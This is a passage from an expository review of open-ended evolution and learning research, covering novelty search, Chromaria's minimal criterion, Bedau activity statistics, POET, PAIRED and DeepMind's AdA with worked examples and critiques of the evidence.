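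*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) keeps the goal but divides it into parts. In its deceptive maze, a robot earns a reward at each step for the distance it has moved towards the goal. The maze is split into 4, 16 or 64 regions, and the reward earned in each region is a separate sub-goal. To choose each parent, the algorithm shuffles the sub-goals and keeps only the robots that do best on the first. It then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on until one robot remains or the sub-goals run out. Because the order changes for every parent, a robot that excels in one region can have offspring even if its total score is poor.

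The search failed with a single goal, but with sub-goals it found robots that reached the goal, and did so faster than MAP-Elites, which stores the best candidate found for each kind of behaviour. Boldi and colleagues ran each version ten times and did not test novelty search itself, so they haven't shown that sub-goals are better than novelty. They do show that sub-goals can also overcome deception. Like novelty search, sub-goals preserve stepping stones that a single score would discard.

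Sub-goals are a less promising way to sustain novelty. Boldi and colleagues also used them to find a knight's tour, a route on which a chess knight visits all 64 squares exactly once. A knight that has completed the tour has achieved every sub-goal, so finding anything else can't improve the score.

### Who decides what counts as new

Novelty search has no goal, but someone still has to decide which behaviours count as different. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) says the behaviour space is usually designed by hand, using prior knowledge of the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) goes further and argues that exploration, diversity and final reward all depend on the designer's beliefs.

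A poor choice of how to describe behavior can undo most of novelty search's advantage. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the harder maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Under that measure, two robots at opposite ends of the maze count as the same if they finish equally far from the goal, so the search can discard the one on the correct route.

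Different reasonable measures of behaviour can also lead novelty search to different strategies. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* describes seven simulated robots that had to gather into one group in a walled arena. When the researchers recorded the robots' average distance from the centre of the group, novelty search often evolved robots that used the walls to find one another. When they recorded the number of separate clusters, it evolved robots that followed each other until they formed a single moving file. Goal-directed search usually produced robots that drove in large circles and stopped when they met. The goal-directed score was not deceptive in this task, and novelty search achieved comparable scores at best, but it found kinds of solution that goal-directed search had missed. The researchers knew of no earlier report of robots evolving to gather by using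 walls. An inspector who listed only the strategies from goal-directed runs would have missed this one, although the arena allowed it.

Designers can also measure too many features of behaviour. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can perform poorly when the behaviour space is vast or includes features unrelated to the task, so the study also rewarded progress towards the goal. Such mixtures are still in use. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026), for example, treats pure novelty search and a weighted sum of novelty and performance as two separate problems.

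### Room that takes skill to use

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search with a small behaviour space by laying a grid over the closed maze and treating all end points in the same square as identical. Even with a two-by-two grid, which allows only four behaviours, novelty search consistently solved the harder maze. But once robots have finished in all four squares, nothing a later robot does can count as new, so a process needs a larger behaviour space to keep producing new behaviours.

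The size of the space may also affect which robots leave descendants. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux and Laflaquière, 2020) cites earlier work showing that unbounded behaviour spaces favour individuals whose offspring vary widely, because such offspring are more likely to reach unoccupied places. The paper's own experiments show that novelty search favours these individuals in bounded spaces too. However, offspring can vary widely without being useful, for example by scattering across open ground without being able to navigate.

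The block floor can have unlimited room of either kind. If the floor has no edge, the agent can always make a new layout by carrying a block one square further than before. Like the open ground around the maze, this supplies endless novelty, but the agent learns nothing from it after the first few trips. The agent could instead have unlimited blocks and be able to stack them to any height, but climb only one block at a time. Each taller tower then requires a taller staircase, so the agent has to build on what it has already made to reach anything new.

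Lehman and Stanley suggested that a designer could add a minimal criterion where the environment doesn't impose such demands. A candidate must meet this criterion before its novelty counts.

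## Conditions proposed by artificial-life research

In the maze with two walls missing, a suitable minimal criterion would be that a robot has to stay inside. Driving off across the empty ground would then earn a robot nothing, however new its end point was. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, made a pass mark of this kind one of four conditions that, on their hypothesis, every open-ended evolutionary process must meet:

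1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways to meet that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not cap their size or complexity.

On Earth, the criterion is to develop and maintain a working reproductive apparatus. Unlike a score, a criterion doesn't rank the individuals that pass. Soros and Stanley left ranking out on purpose because nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others, and a ranking could discard one that would have. A drawback of the criterion is that evolution can't begin with random individuals. None of them would pass, so somebody has to find one that does.

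Soros and Stanley argue that new opportunities have to come from the inhabitants, because no human designer could write an endless series of tasks. The inhabitants also have to choose among the opportunities themselves, because a designer who assigned them would have to anticipate ways of life that don't exist yet. Soros and Stanley claim that the four conditions are necessary but leave open whether they are sufficient.

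### Chromaria

To test the conditions, Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat white world with a coloured border. Its creatures, called Chromarians, are small coloured shapes. Each starts at the centre and has 200 time steps to find a place to plant itself. A neural network steers it, using a ten-by-ten grid of sensors that detect the colours beneath and just ahead of it. The Chromarian gets one attempt at planting, which succeeds only if its colours roughly match those its sensors detect.

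The program compares the colours by sorting every pixel into one of eight colours and adding up the differences between the two sets of proportions. A Chromarian can plant only where the total is less than 1. One that is 60% magenta and 40% blue can plant where its sensors show 50% magenta, 20% blue and 30% white, because the differences add up to 0.6. On plain white ground they add up to 2, the largest possible total.

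A Chromarian that fails to plant disappears. If it succeeds, its body stays in the world permanently and it joins a queue of up to 100 parents that take turns reproducing. There are no predators, and parents don't compete to reproduce. At first, only the border has suitable colours. Each new body adds colours elsewhere, and later Chromarians can plant on top of it.

Soros and Stanley removed the second condition by making Chromarians unable to sense one another. The test for a place to plant depends on what the sensors detect, so other Chromarians' bodies no longer counted as places to plant. They ran the intact and altered worlds ten times each, five from each of two starting Chromarians, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread inwards from the border and formed new colour groups in every intact run, but in none of the altered runs.

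They also recorded each Chromarian's position ten times during its life and calculated how much the positions varied. For the first starting Chromarian, the average variance was 1,579 in the intact world and 625 in the altered one. For the second, it was 1,273 and 380. These numbers measure how varied the paths were over a whole run but not whether new paths were still appearing at the end, so the evidence for stagnation is mainly the pictures of the worlds.

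Hiding the bodies removed landmarks as well as places to plant. Chromarians steer by what they sense, so some of the lost variety may have come from having less to steer by. A cleaner experiment would let Chromarians sense the bodies but not plant on them.

### Stricter and looser criteria

Soros, Cheney and Stanley followed up with *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), which varied how closely the colours had to match. They ran Chromaria 50 times, for 350,000 reproductions each. To measure variety, they divided the possible colourings into 216 bins and counted how many the population ever filled. They also counted the separate colour groups among the current parents, treating neighbouring bins as one group.

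| Criterion | Share of colours that must match | Runs | Bins filled | Average number of colour groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (95%) | More than 80% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 |
| Moderate (87.5%) | More than 50% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 |
| Forgiving (75%) | Any overlap | 10 | 216 | 8.6 |
| None | No test | 10 | 216 | 12.2 |

The second column follows from the matching formula. The differences can't add up to more than 2, and a "75% match" allows any total below 2, so a single shared colour is enough for a match.

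Under the strict criterion, the world hardly changed over hundreds of thousands of reproductions. The forgiving criterion produced the widest range of behaviour. With no criterion, the world was chaotic at first. It then stopped changing because the Chromarians lost the ability even to try to plant; many crashed into walls.

Soros and colleagues conclude that a minimal criterion is necessary for open-ended evolution. But in the runs without one, every Chromarian had an offspring whether or not it tried to plant, so nothing preserved the ability to plant. Only the bodies of those that tried appear in the world, so it stopped changing once they stopped trying. The parents' colours were still more varied than in any other version. The experiment shows that useful behaviour decays when reproduction doesn't depend on it, while less interesting variety can continue. It also suggests that the criterion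 can be very easy to meet, since the forgiving version required little more than moving away, trying to plant and sharing one colour with the ground. POET, which alters terrain for simulated walkers, also uses a minimal criterion.

### Taylor's five requirements

In *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2015) proposes a different list of five requirements, which he claims are sufficient as well as necessary. The table lists them beside the closest conditions from Soros and Stanley.

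| Taylor | Soros and Stanley |
|---|---|
| Individuals robust enough to survive and reproduce | A minimal criterion for reproduction |
| A medium that allows practically unlimited kinds of individuals and interactions | No cap on size or complexity |
| Individuals that can produce offspring more complex than themselves | No cap on size or complexity |
| Mutations that often lead from one viable individual to another | Not one of the four, though they assume a good genetic representation |
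| A continuing drive to explore | New individuals create new ways to meet the criterion |
| No counterpart | Individuals choose how they interact |

Both lists include room for new forms and some way for inhabitants to change one another's prospects. Taylor uses "drive" to mean that the traits that help an organism survive must keep changing. This can happen when other organisms evolve or alter their surroundings, or when organisms migrate to new environments. He gives competition for limited resources as one way to create selection, whereas Chromaria has no explicit competition.

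Some of Taylor's requirements can conflict. Tierra and Avida, the worlds of self-copying programs, stop programs from overwriting one another's memory. This protection made the programs robust enough to evolve for long periods, which hadn't been possible in an earlier system called Core War, but it also isolated them and limited how they could interact.

### Unbounded evolution in a finite system

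Both lists are about evolution. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016), Adams, Zenil and colleagues asked what would let part of any finite system keep doing new things.

A finite system with a fixed rule and no randomness must eventually repeat itself. If it has six possible states, it must return to an earlier one within six steps, and it then repeats the same loop forever. The maximum number of steps before a state recurs is the Poincaré recurrence time. For a row of *w* cells that each hold 0 or 1, this is 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps, or 8 for three cells and 128 for seven.

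Adams and colleagues divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that can change the organism's rule. They give two definitions:

- Unbounded evolution: the organism's series of states, or of rules, goes on without repeating for longer than the recurrence time of an isolated system of the same size.
- Innovation: no isolated system with a fixed rule could have produced the organism's series of states.

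They count an organism as open-ended if it meets both definitions. In their example, an organism with six possible states switches between two rules and passes through states 3, 5, 6, 6, 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 4, 1, 5, 6, 4, 1 and so on. Under a fixed rule, an organism that went from 6 to 6 would stay there forever. This one moves on to 4 because its rule has changed, so it is innovative. Its evolution also counts as unbounded, because it doesn't enter its final loop of 5, 6, 4 and 1 until the eighth place, past the limit of six. The evolution is unbounded only in the sense that the organism takes longer to start looping than an isolated system could.

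For their experiments, Adams and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule specifies an output of 0 or 1 for each, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers let the organism's rule change at every step in one of three ways:

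- State-dependent: the program checks each three-cell pattern that appears in the organism. If the pattern is at least as common there as in the environment, the program flips the rule's output for it.
- Environment-driven: the environment has eight cells, and their values become the organism's next rule.
- Random: each of the rule's eight outputs has a 50% chance of flipping.

In one state-dependent example, only the pattern 101 was common enough in the organism to trigger a change. Flipping the output for 101 turned rule 30 (00011110) into rule 62 (00111110).

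The next table shows the percentage of sampled organisms that met both definitions. The state-dependent organisms appear twice, once with an environment their own size and once with an environment 2.5 times larger.

| Organism's width (cells) | State-dependent, equal environment | State-dependent, larger environment | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
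| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.00047 |

Environment-driven rules did best for the three smallest organism sizes, but Adams and colleagues favour state-dependent rules because those rules kept working in larger organisms. The researchers found no open-ended cases with environment-driven rules in organisms of eight cells or more. An environment of eight cells that follows a fixed rule usually starts repeating early, and the organism's rules then repeat with it. With state-dependent rules, the same environment can change the organism differently depending on the organism's current state and rule. Random changes eventually made every organism alternate between all zeros and all ones.

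The state-dependent method differs from the environment-driven method in two ways. It lets the organism influence its own rule, and it works with an environment of any size because it compares how common patterns are, while the environment-driven method copies exactly eight cells. None of the three methods used pattern frequencies from the environment alone, so some of the state-dependent method's advantage may come from being able to use a larger environment and not from the organism's influence over its rule.

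In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues later compared several ways of changing the rules in networks of 100 on–off switches. Their score is high when a network settles into one long-lasting cycle of states after another. Random changes to the rules again did poorly. Occasionally changing from one complete set of rules to another did best in sparsely connected networks that updated every switch at once, but scored almost zero in networks with uneven connections and a random order of updates. The researchers suggest that dependence on a system's own state is necessary but not sufficient.

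The organisms in Adams and colleagues' experiments couldn't change their environments. The researchers expected richer behaviour if organisms could, but left this for others to test. Their results therefore support letting an organism's state affect its own rules, which is different from letting organisms create opportunities for each other.

### Activity that grows without novelty

Bedau's activity statistics measure how long the components of an evolving system persist. A component can be a gene, an individual or a species. Its activity is the number of time steps it has been present, and falls to zero if it dies out. Total activity is the sum of the activities of all the components that currently exist.

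Suppose the components are genes that set an animal's speed:

| Gene | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Speed 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Speed 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total activity | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Total activity can grow without limit in a system that has stopped producing anything new. If the gene for speed 3 survived forever and no other gene ever appeared, total activity would still rise by one at every step.

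Researchers therefore also run a "shadow" of the simulation. Every birth or death in the simulation causes one in the shadow, but the shadow picks the component at random. Subtracting the shadow's activity shows how much of a gene's persistence is due to more than luck. If the gene for speed 3 is present for four steps in the simulation and three in the shadow, its adjusted activity is 1. The new-activity statistic counts only genes whose adjusted activity has just become large enough to suggest that they are useful. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used new activity, average activity and diversity to sort systems into three classes, according to whether adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded.

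The Tree of Life Simulation (ToLSim), which de Pinho and Sinapayen tested in 2026, shows why the adjustment matters. Its agents move around a grid, eat other agents that their sensors can detect, and clone themselves, often with mutations. Over 2 million time steps, total activity appeared to grow without bound in 8 of 20 runs. It levelled off in 4, and the trend was unclear in the other 8. But in all 20 runs, new activity stayed at or near zero and adjusted total activity was bounded. De Pinho and Sinapayen say this suggests that ToLSim isn't open-ended, though they judged the curves by eye.

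Passing the full test may not show that a system is open-ended either. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley built a series of toy models and eventually got one to show unbounded activity. He found the models' success so underwhelming that he concluded open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measured. Soros and Stanley wanted to allow for open-ended evolution without explicit competition, so they avoided the test's statistics, which track adaptive success.

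### One known case

Any list of conditions is hard to test because life on Earth is the clearest known example of open-ended evolution. Soros and Stanley reason that natural evolution must meet every condition on a credible list, while each artificial system so far probably fails at least one. Many different lists would pass that check, because life on Earth differs from a computer simulation in age, size, chemistry and much else, and one success isn't enough to tell which differences matter.

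Soros and Stanley made Chromaria deliberately unlike Earth, partly to find out which features of nature are essential. If Chromaria were clearly open-ended, it would be a second example of open-ended evolution, after Earth, but they claim only to have seen hints of open-ended behaviour. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, also draws on evidence from human culture. He argues that variation, heredity and selection are sufficient only for a limited type of evolution.

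In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) show mathematically that finding the states to which a system would be adapted can be undecidable, meaning that no single procedure could always give the right answer. They conjecture that nontrivial evolutionary systems need this property. Their argument depends on how they define adaptation and complexity, not on the history of life.

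Removal experiments can show only that a feature made a difference in one world, by one measure, over a run of a certain length. To show that open-ended evolution requires the feature, researchers would need to start with a world that really is open-ended and rule out every possible substitute for the feature. In Chromaria, for example, researchers could have kept changing the border's colour while leaving the Chromarians unable to sense one another. If the population had continued to diversify, the experiment would have shown that Chromarians need new opportunities, but not that they need to get them from each other. Laboratory evolution with bacteria allows similar experiments on living organisms.

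Withholding a feature prevents new strategies in a particular environment only if nothing else there can take its place. Confirming this requires identifying the possible substitutes, but not proving that the feature is necessary in every environment.

### Opportunities created by the inhabitants

The Chromaria experiment is the most direct evidence here that inhabitants help sustain novelty by creating opportunities for one another. ToLSim suggests that the presence of other inhabitants isn't enough. Every agent in ToLSim is potential food for others, and a mutation in one can change which predators detect it, but the kind of opportunity never changes because an agent can gain only energy from another. Soros and Stanley had warned that interactions as limited as predators bumping into prey might not create the new opportunities their second condition requires.

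In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, Taylor (2018) separates exploratory novelty, which recombines or adjusts what a model of the system already describes, from novelty that requires people to extend the model or add a new concept. Longer limbs on a simulated creature would be exploratory, while flight in a population that had only walked would require a new concept. Organisms can keep exploratory novelty going through arms races or by altering their surroundings, because both change which traits are useful. But Taylor argues that these interactions don't add to the space of possible forms and behaviours.

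He looks for the source of larger novelties in the materials organisms are made from and the laws of the world they live in. Physical parts usually have several properties, so a structure that evolved for one purpose may turn out to serve another. Most simulated worlds lack such parts.

On the block floor, an agent at the top of another's staircase can only stack more blocks. If the blocks also conducted electricity, one agent could build a wall as a barrier and another could later use it as a wire.

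## Environments that evolve alongside their learners

Chromaria's inhabitants changed their world by leaving their bodies in it. Other systems use an algorithm to change the environment while the learners train. In Brant and Stanley's 2017 system, a robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The system therefore discarded every maze that no robot could solve yet, including any that a robot could have learned to solve.

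Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, introduced an algorithm that keeps such problems and trains a learner on each one.

### How POET works

POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on two-dimensional terrains. A small neural network controls each walker's hips and knees, using 24 readings of its body and the ground ahead. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or using force, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a terrain when it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

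A few parameters describe each terrain: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and roughness. These parameters are the environment encoding, which determines what terrains are possible. Each parameter has a cap. The maximum stump height, for example, starts at 0.4 units and can rise by 0.2 per mutation to a cap of 5, so a line of descent can raise it only 23 times.

POET starts with one untrained walker on flat ground and repeats three tasks:

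1. It creates new terrains by slightly changing the parameters of terrains whose walkers score at least 200.
2. It trains each walker on its own terrain. The training method tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.
3. It tries walkers on each other's terrains. If a visitor outscores the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

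POET uses a minimal criterion with an added maximum, and keeps a new terrain only if the walker assigned to it scores between 50 and 300. A score below 50 suggests that the terrain is too hard to learn from, and a score above 300 suggests that the walker has little left to learn there. Success requires a score of only 230, so POET can keep a terrain that the walker already crosses, but inefficiently.

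POET gives priority to the most novel of the terrains that pass. It measures a terrain's novelty by its average distance from the most similar terrains already produced, much as novelty search does for robots. POET limits the number of active terrains and removes the oldest to make room for new ones.

### Terrains that direct training could not solve

To find out whether walkers needed this process, Wang and colleagues trained walkers from scratch on five terrains that POET had created and solved. They used POET's training method and made five attempts per terrain. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. Most of these walkers learned to approach an obstacle and freeze, which earned a few points and avoided the penalty for falling. The terrains were deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense, because the score rewarded a habit that prevented success.

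Wang and colleagues also tried a hand-made curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the parameters in small random steps towards those of a target terrain. The walker moved on whenever it scored 200, and it got as much training as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors. They graded the targets by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 units tall, gaps at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. Walkers trained this way often solved targets that met one condition ("challenging"), but failed on those that met two ("very challenging") or all three ("extremely challenging").

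Both comparisons used only target terrains that POET had solved. They therefore show that POET solved terrains that more direct methods didn't, but not that it would do better on a terrain chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues say POET can't guarantee reaching such a terrain.

### How a walker learned to stand up

The curriculum followed a single path, while POET follows many and lets walkers move between them. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along without fully standing up, which worked well enough that further training there never changed it. At iteration 400, POET created a child of the flat terrain with small stumps and placed a copy of the walker there. The copy kept tripping, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand and jump over the stumps.

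At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the standing walker back to the flat terrain, where it replaced its kneeling relative. After equal amounts of training, the kneeling gait scored 309 and the standing gait 349. Training on stumps had led to better walking on flat ground, an approach a curriculum designer would have had little reason to try.

Transfers were common. In each of three runs, POET tested groups of walkers from other terrains about 19,000 times, and about half of these tests led to a transfer. Scores vary between attempts, so a walker can win by luck, and the number of transfers doesn't prove that they were useful. Three runs with transfer turned off provide stronger evidence. With the same encoding and walkers, POET still created and solved terrains, but none that were extremely challenging.

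### A richer terrain and a new measure of novelty

POET would eventually run out of terrains because its parameters were capped. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of parameters with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so terrains can become more intricate over time. In principle, such networks can describe any landscape at any resolution.

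It also made the old measure of novelty useless, since there were no longer any stump heights or gap widths to compare. The replacement compares terrains by how they rank the walkers:

1. Test every current and archived walker on the terrain.
2. Treat all very low scores as equal, and all very high scores as equal, because differences among hopeless or fully competent walkers say little about what remains to be learned.
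3. Replace the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst walker to 0.5 for the best.
4. Measure the distance between two terrains' lists of ranks, and average the distances to the five nearest terrains.

Suppose there are three walkers, and walker C keeps one leg raised. This wastes energy on flat ground but helps with stumps.

| Terrain | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
|---|---|---|---|
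| Flat ground | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gentle slope | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stumps | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The slope looks different from flat ground but is at distance 0 from it, because both rank the walkers identically. The stumps are at distance √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22. A terrain therefore counts as new if it favours different walkers, and nobody has to specify which physical features matter. The result depends on which walkers exist, since without walker C the stumps would have ranked the other two just as flat ground did.

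On the original encoding, POET needed about 82% more computation with the new measure than with the hand-designed one to produce terrains of the same variety and difficulty. A stricter transfer test offset some of this increase. A visitor now had to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, first without training and again after one training step. If it failed the first comparison, POET skipped the training step. With this test alone, the original system needed about 80% as much computation to achieve the same results. The share of contests that visitors won fell from 50% to 22%, which suggests that many of the earlier replacements had been due to luck.

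### Counting what is new

Wang and colleagues also wanted to measure whether a run was still inventing anything. Their measure is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A terrain adds one to the count if it meets two requirements:

- It is neither too hard nor too easy when judged against all the walkers from the run so far, including archived ones.
- The system eventually solves it.

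If a run produced 100 terrains, of which 30 were too easy for some archived walker and another 20 were never solved, its count would be 50. Excluding the easy terrains stops a system from getting credit for repeating old challenges, and excluding the unsolved ones stops it from getting credit for impossible ones. The count can't fall, so a flat line means the run has stopped producing terrains that qualify.

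Both versions of POET started at a similar rate, but the original levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET slowed slightly after 30,000 but continued almost linearly until the experiment ended at 60,000. Wang and colleagues attribute this slowdown to harder terrains, which need more training before they can be used to generate new ones, rather than to a shortage of possible terrains. They did not publish the data behind this explanation.

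The researchers attribute the original POET's plateau to its encoding. Their comparison doesn't isolate the encoding, because Enhanced POET also had a new novelty measure and a new transfer test. But when they tried each of these with the original encoding, the algorithm reached the same range of difficulty as before. The evidence for their explanation is good but not conclusive, because a full test would also have run the improved algorithm on the old encoding for 60,000 iterations.

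Direct training again failed on the later terrains. Wang and colleagues picked a difficult terrain from the beginning, middle and end of each of five runs. They trained new walkers on these with POET's own method and with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also tried a curriculum that changed the ground from flat to its final shape 2% at a time. These approaches could solve the early terrains but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones.

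Even the richer encoding didn't make the supply of challenges endless. It can describe cliffs of any height, including ones too tall for the walker to climb. Wang and colleagues expect the count to flatten once the walker has crossed everything it physically can.

### Building environments to maximise regret

POET creates many terrains, tests walkers on them, and discards most of the terrains using hand-chosen score limits. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) criticised this as a waste of computation and proposed training a builder to produce suitable environments. In the general problem, which the paper called unsupervised environment design, a developer leaves some of an environment's parameters open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings on which the agent trains.

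Choosing the settings at random is easy, but random walls rarely form a maze. Another option is to reward a builder for making the agent score badly. The builder can then easily win by walling off the goal, which makes the maze impossible and teaches the agent nothing.

Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, prevents this by adding another agent. It trains a builder, a protagonist (the agent the developer wants to train) and an antagonist that attempts the same mazes. For a maze *e*, the protagonist's regret is:

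Regret(*e*) = *U*<sub>A</sub>(*e*) − *U*<sub>P</sub>(*e*)

Here *U*<sub>A</sub>(*e*) is the antagonist's score and *U*<sub>P</sub>(*e*) is the protagonist's. The builder and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, while the protagonist receives its negative. True regret would compare the protagonist with the best possible agent, whose score PAIRED estimates using the antagonist. To reduce noise, both agents attempt each maze several times, and PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best.

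Suppose each agent makes four attempts, and reaching the goal sooner earns more.

| Maze | Antagonist's scores | Protagonist's scores | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8, 0, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Long detour | 0, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Goal walled off | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

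The PAIRED builder gets the most reward from the short detour, whereas a builder rewarded for the protagonist's failures would get the same reward from either of the last two mazes. Because faster solutions score higher, the PAIRED builder tends to choose the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist masters short detours, the regret on those mazes falls to zero and the builder has to find harder ones.

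### What the equilibrium result proves

Dennis and colleagues prove how this contest would end if all three participants learned perfectly. Their result uses minimax regret, which means choosing the strategy whose highest regret in any environment is as low as possible. In the next example, the best possible scores are 0.9 in maze 1 and 0.5 in maze 2.

| Strategy | Score in maze 1 | Score in maze 2 | Regret in maze 1 | Regret in maze 2 | Worst regret |
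|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the left wall | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Explore every turning | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Minimax regret favours exploring, although following the wall has the higher average score. In symbols, the protagonist's strategy *P* minimises the largest regret that any antagonist *A* and maze *e* could produce:

*P* ∈ argmin<sub>*P*</sub> max<sub>*A*, *e*</sub> [*U*<sub>A</sub>(*e*) − *U*<sub>P</sub>(*e*)]

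The theorem requires the three strategies to be in Nash equilibrium, meaning no participant could do better by changing its own strategy alone. It also requires the builder and antagonist to be playing the best strategies they could choose together. The proof treats these two as a single player whose gains are the protagonist's losses, which makes the contest a two-player zero-sum game. The standard minimax theorem for such games then gives the result.

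The second condition matters because the builder and antagonist can get stuck. The builder gains nothing by building mazes if the antagonist can't solve any, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve mazes if the builder makes only empty rooms. Neither can improve alone, but they could expose the protagonist's weakness if both changed at once. Without this condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. That would be true here because both would fail at mazes.

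The theorem guarantees that the agent will be robust, but not that it will keep producing new strategies. At equilibrium, no participant gains by changing its strategy. If the protagonist can match the best possible score in every maze that the parameters allow, regret is zero everywhere and the builder gains nothing by choosing one maze over another. The theorem therefore describes a point where the agent has learned a great deal but its learning levels off.

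In training, PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer solvable routes, while random placement and the builder rewarded when the agent failed did not. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on human-designed mazes. PAIRED agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against that builder and none for agents trained on random mazes. On a harder maze, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did. These figures come from ten trials for each of five training runs.

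The researchers also compared PAIRED with populations of hostile builders and agents, their closest approximation to POET. The populations did no better than random placement. This isn't strong evidence against POET, because by their description the approximation lacks POET's test for terrains that are too hard.

### AdA and its billions of tasks

PAIRED used small grid mazes. DeepMind applied a similar principle on a much larger scale in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes the original version, in which a task combines a world, a game and any other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by the Adaptive Agents Team, added rules that transform objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. The rules can be hidden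 from the agent, which then has to discover them by experiment.

The team's agent, AdA, gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. During training, it learns to use early trials to find out what works and later ones to do it better. On 30 new tasks designed by people, its scores improved from trial to trial about as quickly as human players' scores did.

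XLand allows more than 10<sup>40</sup> tasks. The team sampled a pool of 25 billion of them by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Most tasks in the pool would be too easy or too hard at any given moment, so the team tested two ways of choosing among them:

- No-op filtering tries a task with both AdA and a control that does nothing, then uses the two sets of scores to decide whether AdA could learn from it.
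- Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. It sometimes samples a new task from the pool, which replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive if its estimate is higher.

AdA has no antagonist, so the second method estimates regret from signals such as errors in the agent's predictions. Both methods greatly outperformed random selection, and prioritised level replay did best, especially when AdA had many trials. The chosen tasks became more complex during training, although neither method rewarded complexity. The team ran each version from only one random starting point because results had varied little between them.

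The team tried networks whose main component had between 6 million and 265 million parameters, and larger ones scored higher on new tasks. It also compared the full pool with a smaller one of 200 million tasks. Networks of the same size scored higher with the larger pool, and the larger network gained more. The team suggests that large networks are prone to overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of a small pool instead of general skills.

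The complexity of the tasks mattered as well as their number. When the team compared two pools of the same size but different complexity, making the network larger helped less with the simpler tasks. A billion tasks on a flat floor may therefore be a poorer environment than fewer tasks with hills and obstacles.

The evidence that AdA plateaus is less direct than the evidence for POET, because nobody has produced a curve for AdA like the one that shows the original POET levelling off. Hughes and colleagues place AdA's plateau at about a month of training and think that it would almost certainly stop being open-ended with ten times as much computation. But the Adaptive Agents Team didn't train AdA until it stopped improving, and reported only that the gains had slowed. The team also didn't count new skills. It compared AdA's scores with those of an agent given extra training on the test tasks.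 Such a relative score can level off because little improvement remains to be measured, even if the agent is still finding new ways to earn it.

### The encoding and the learner

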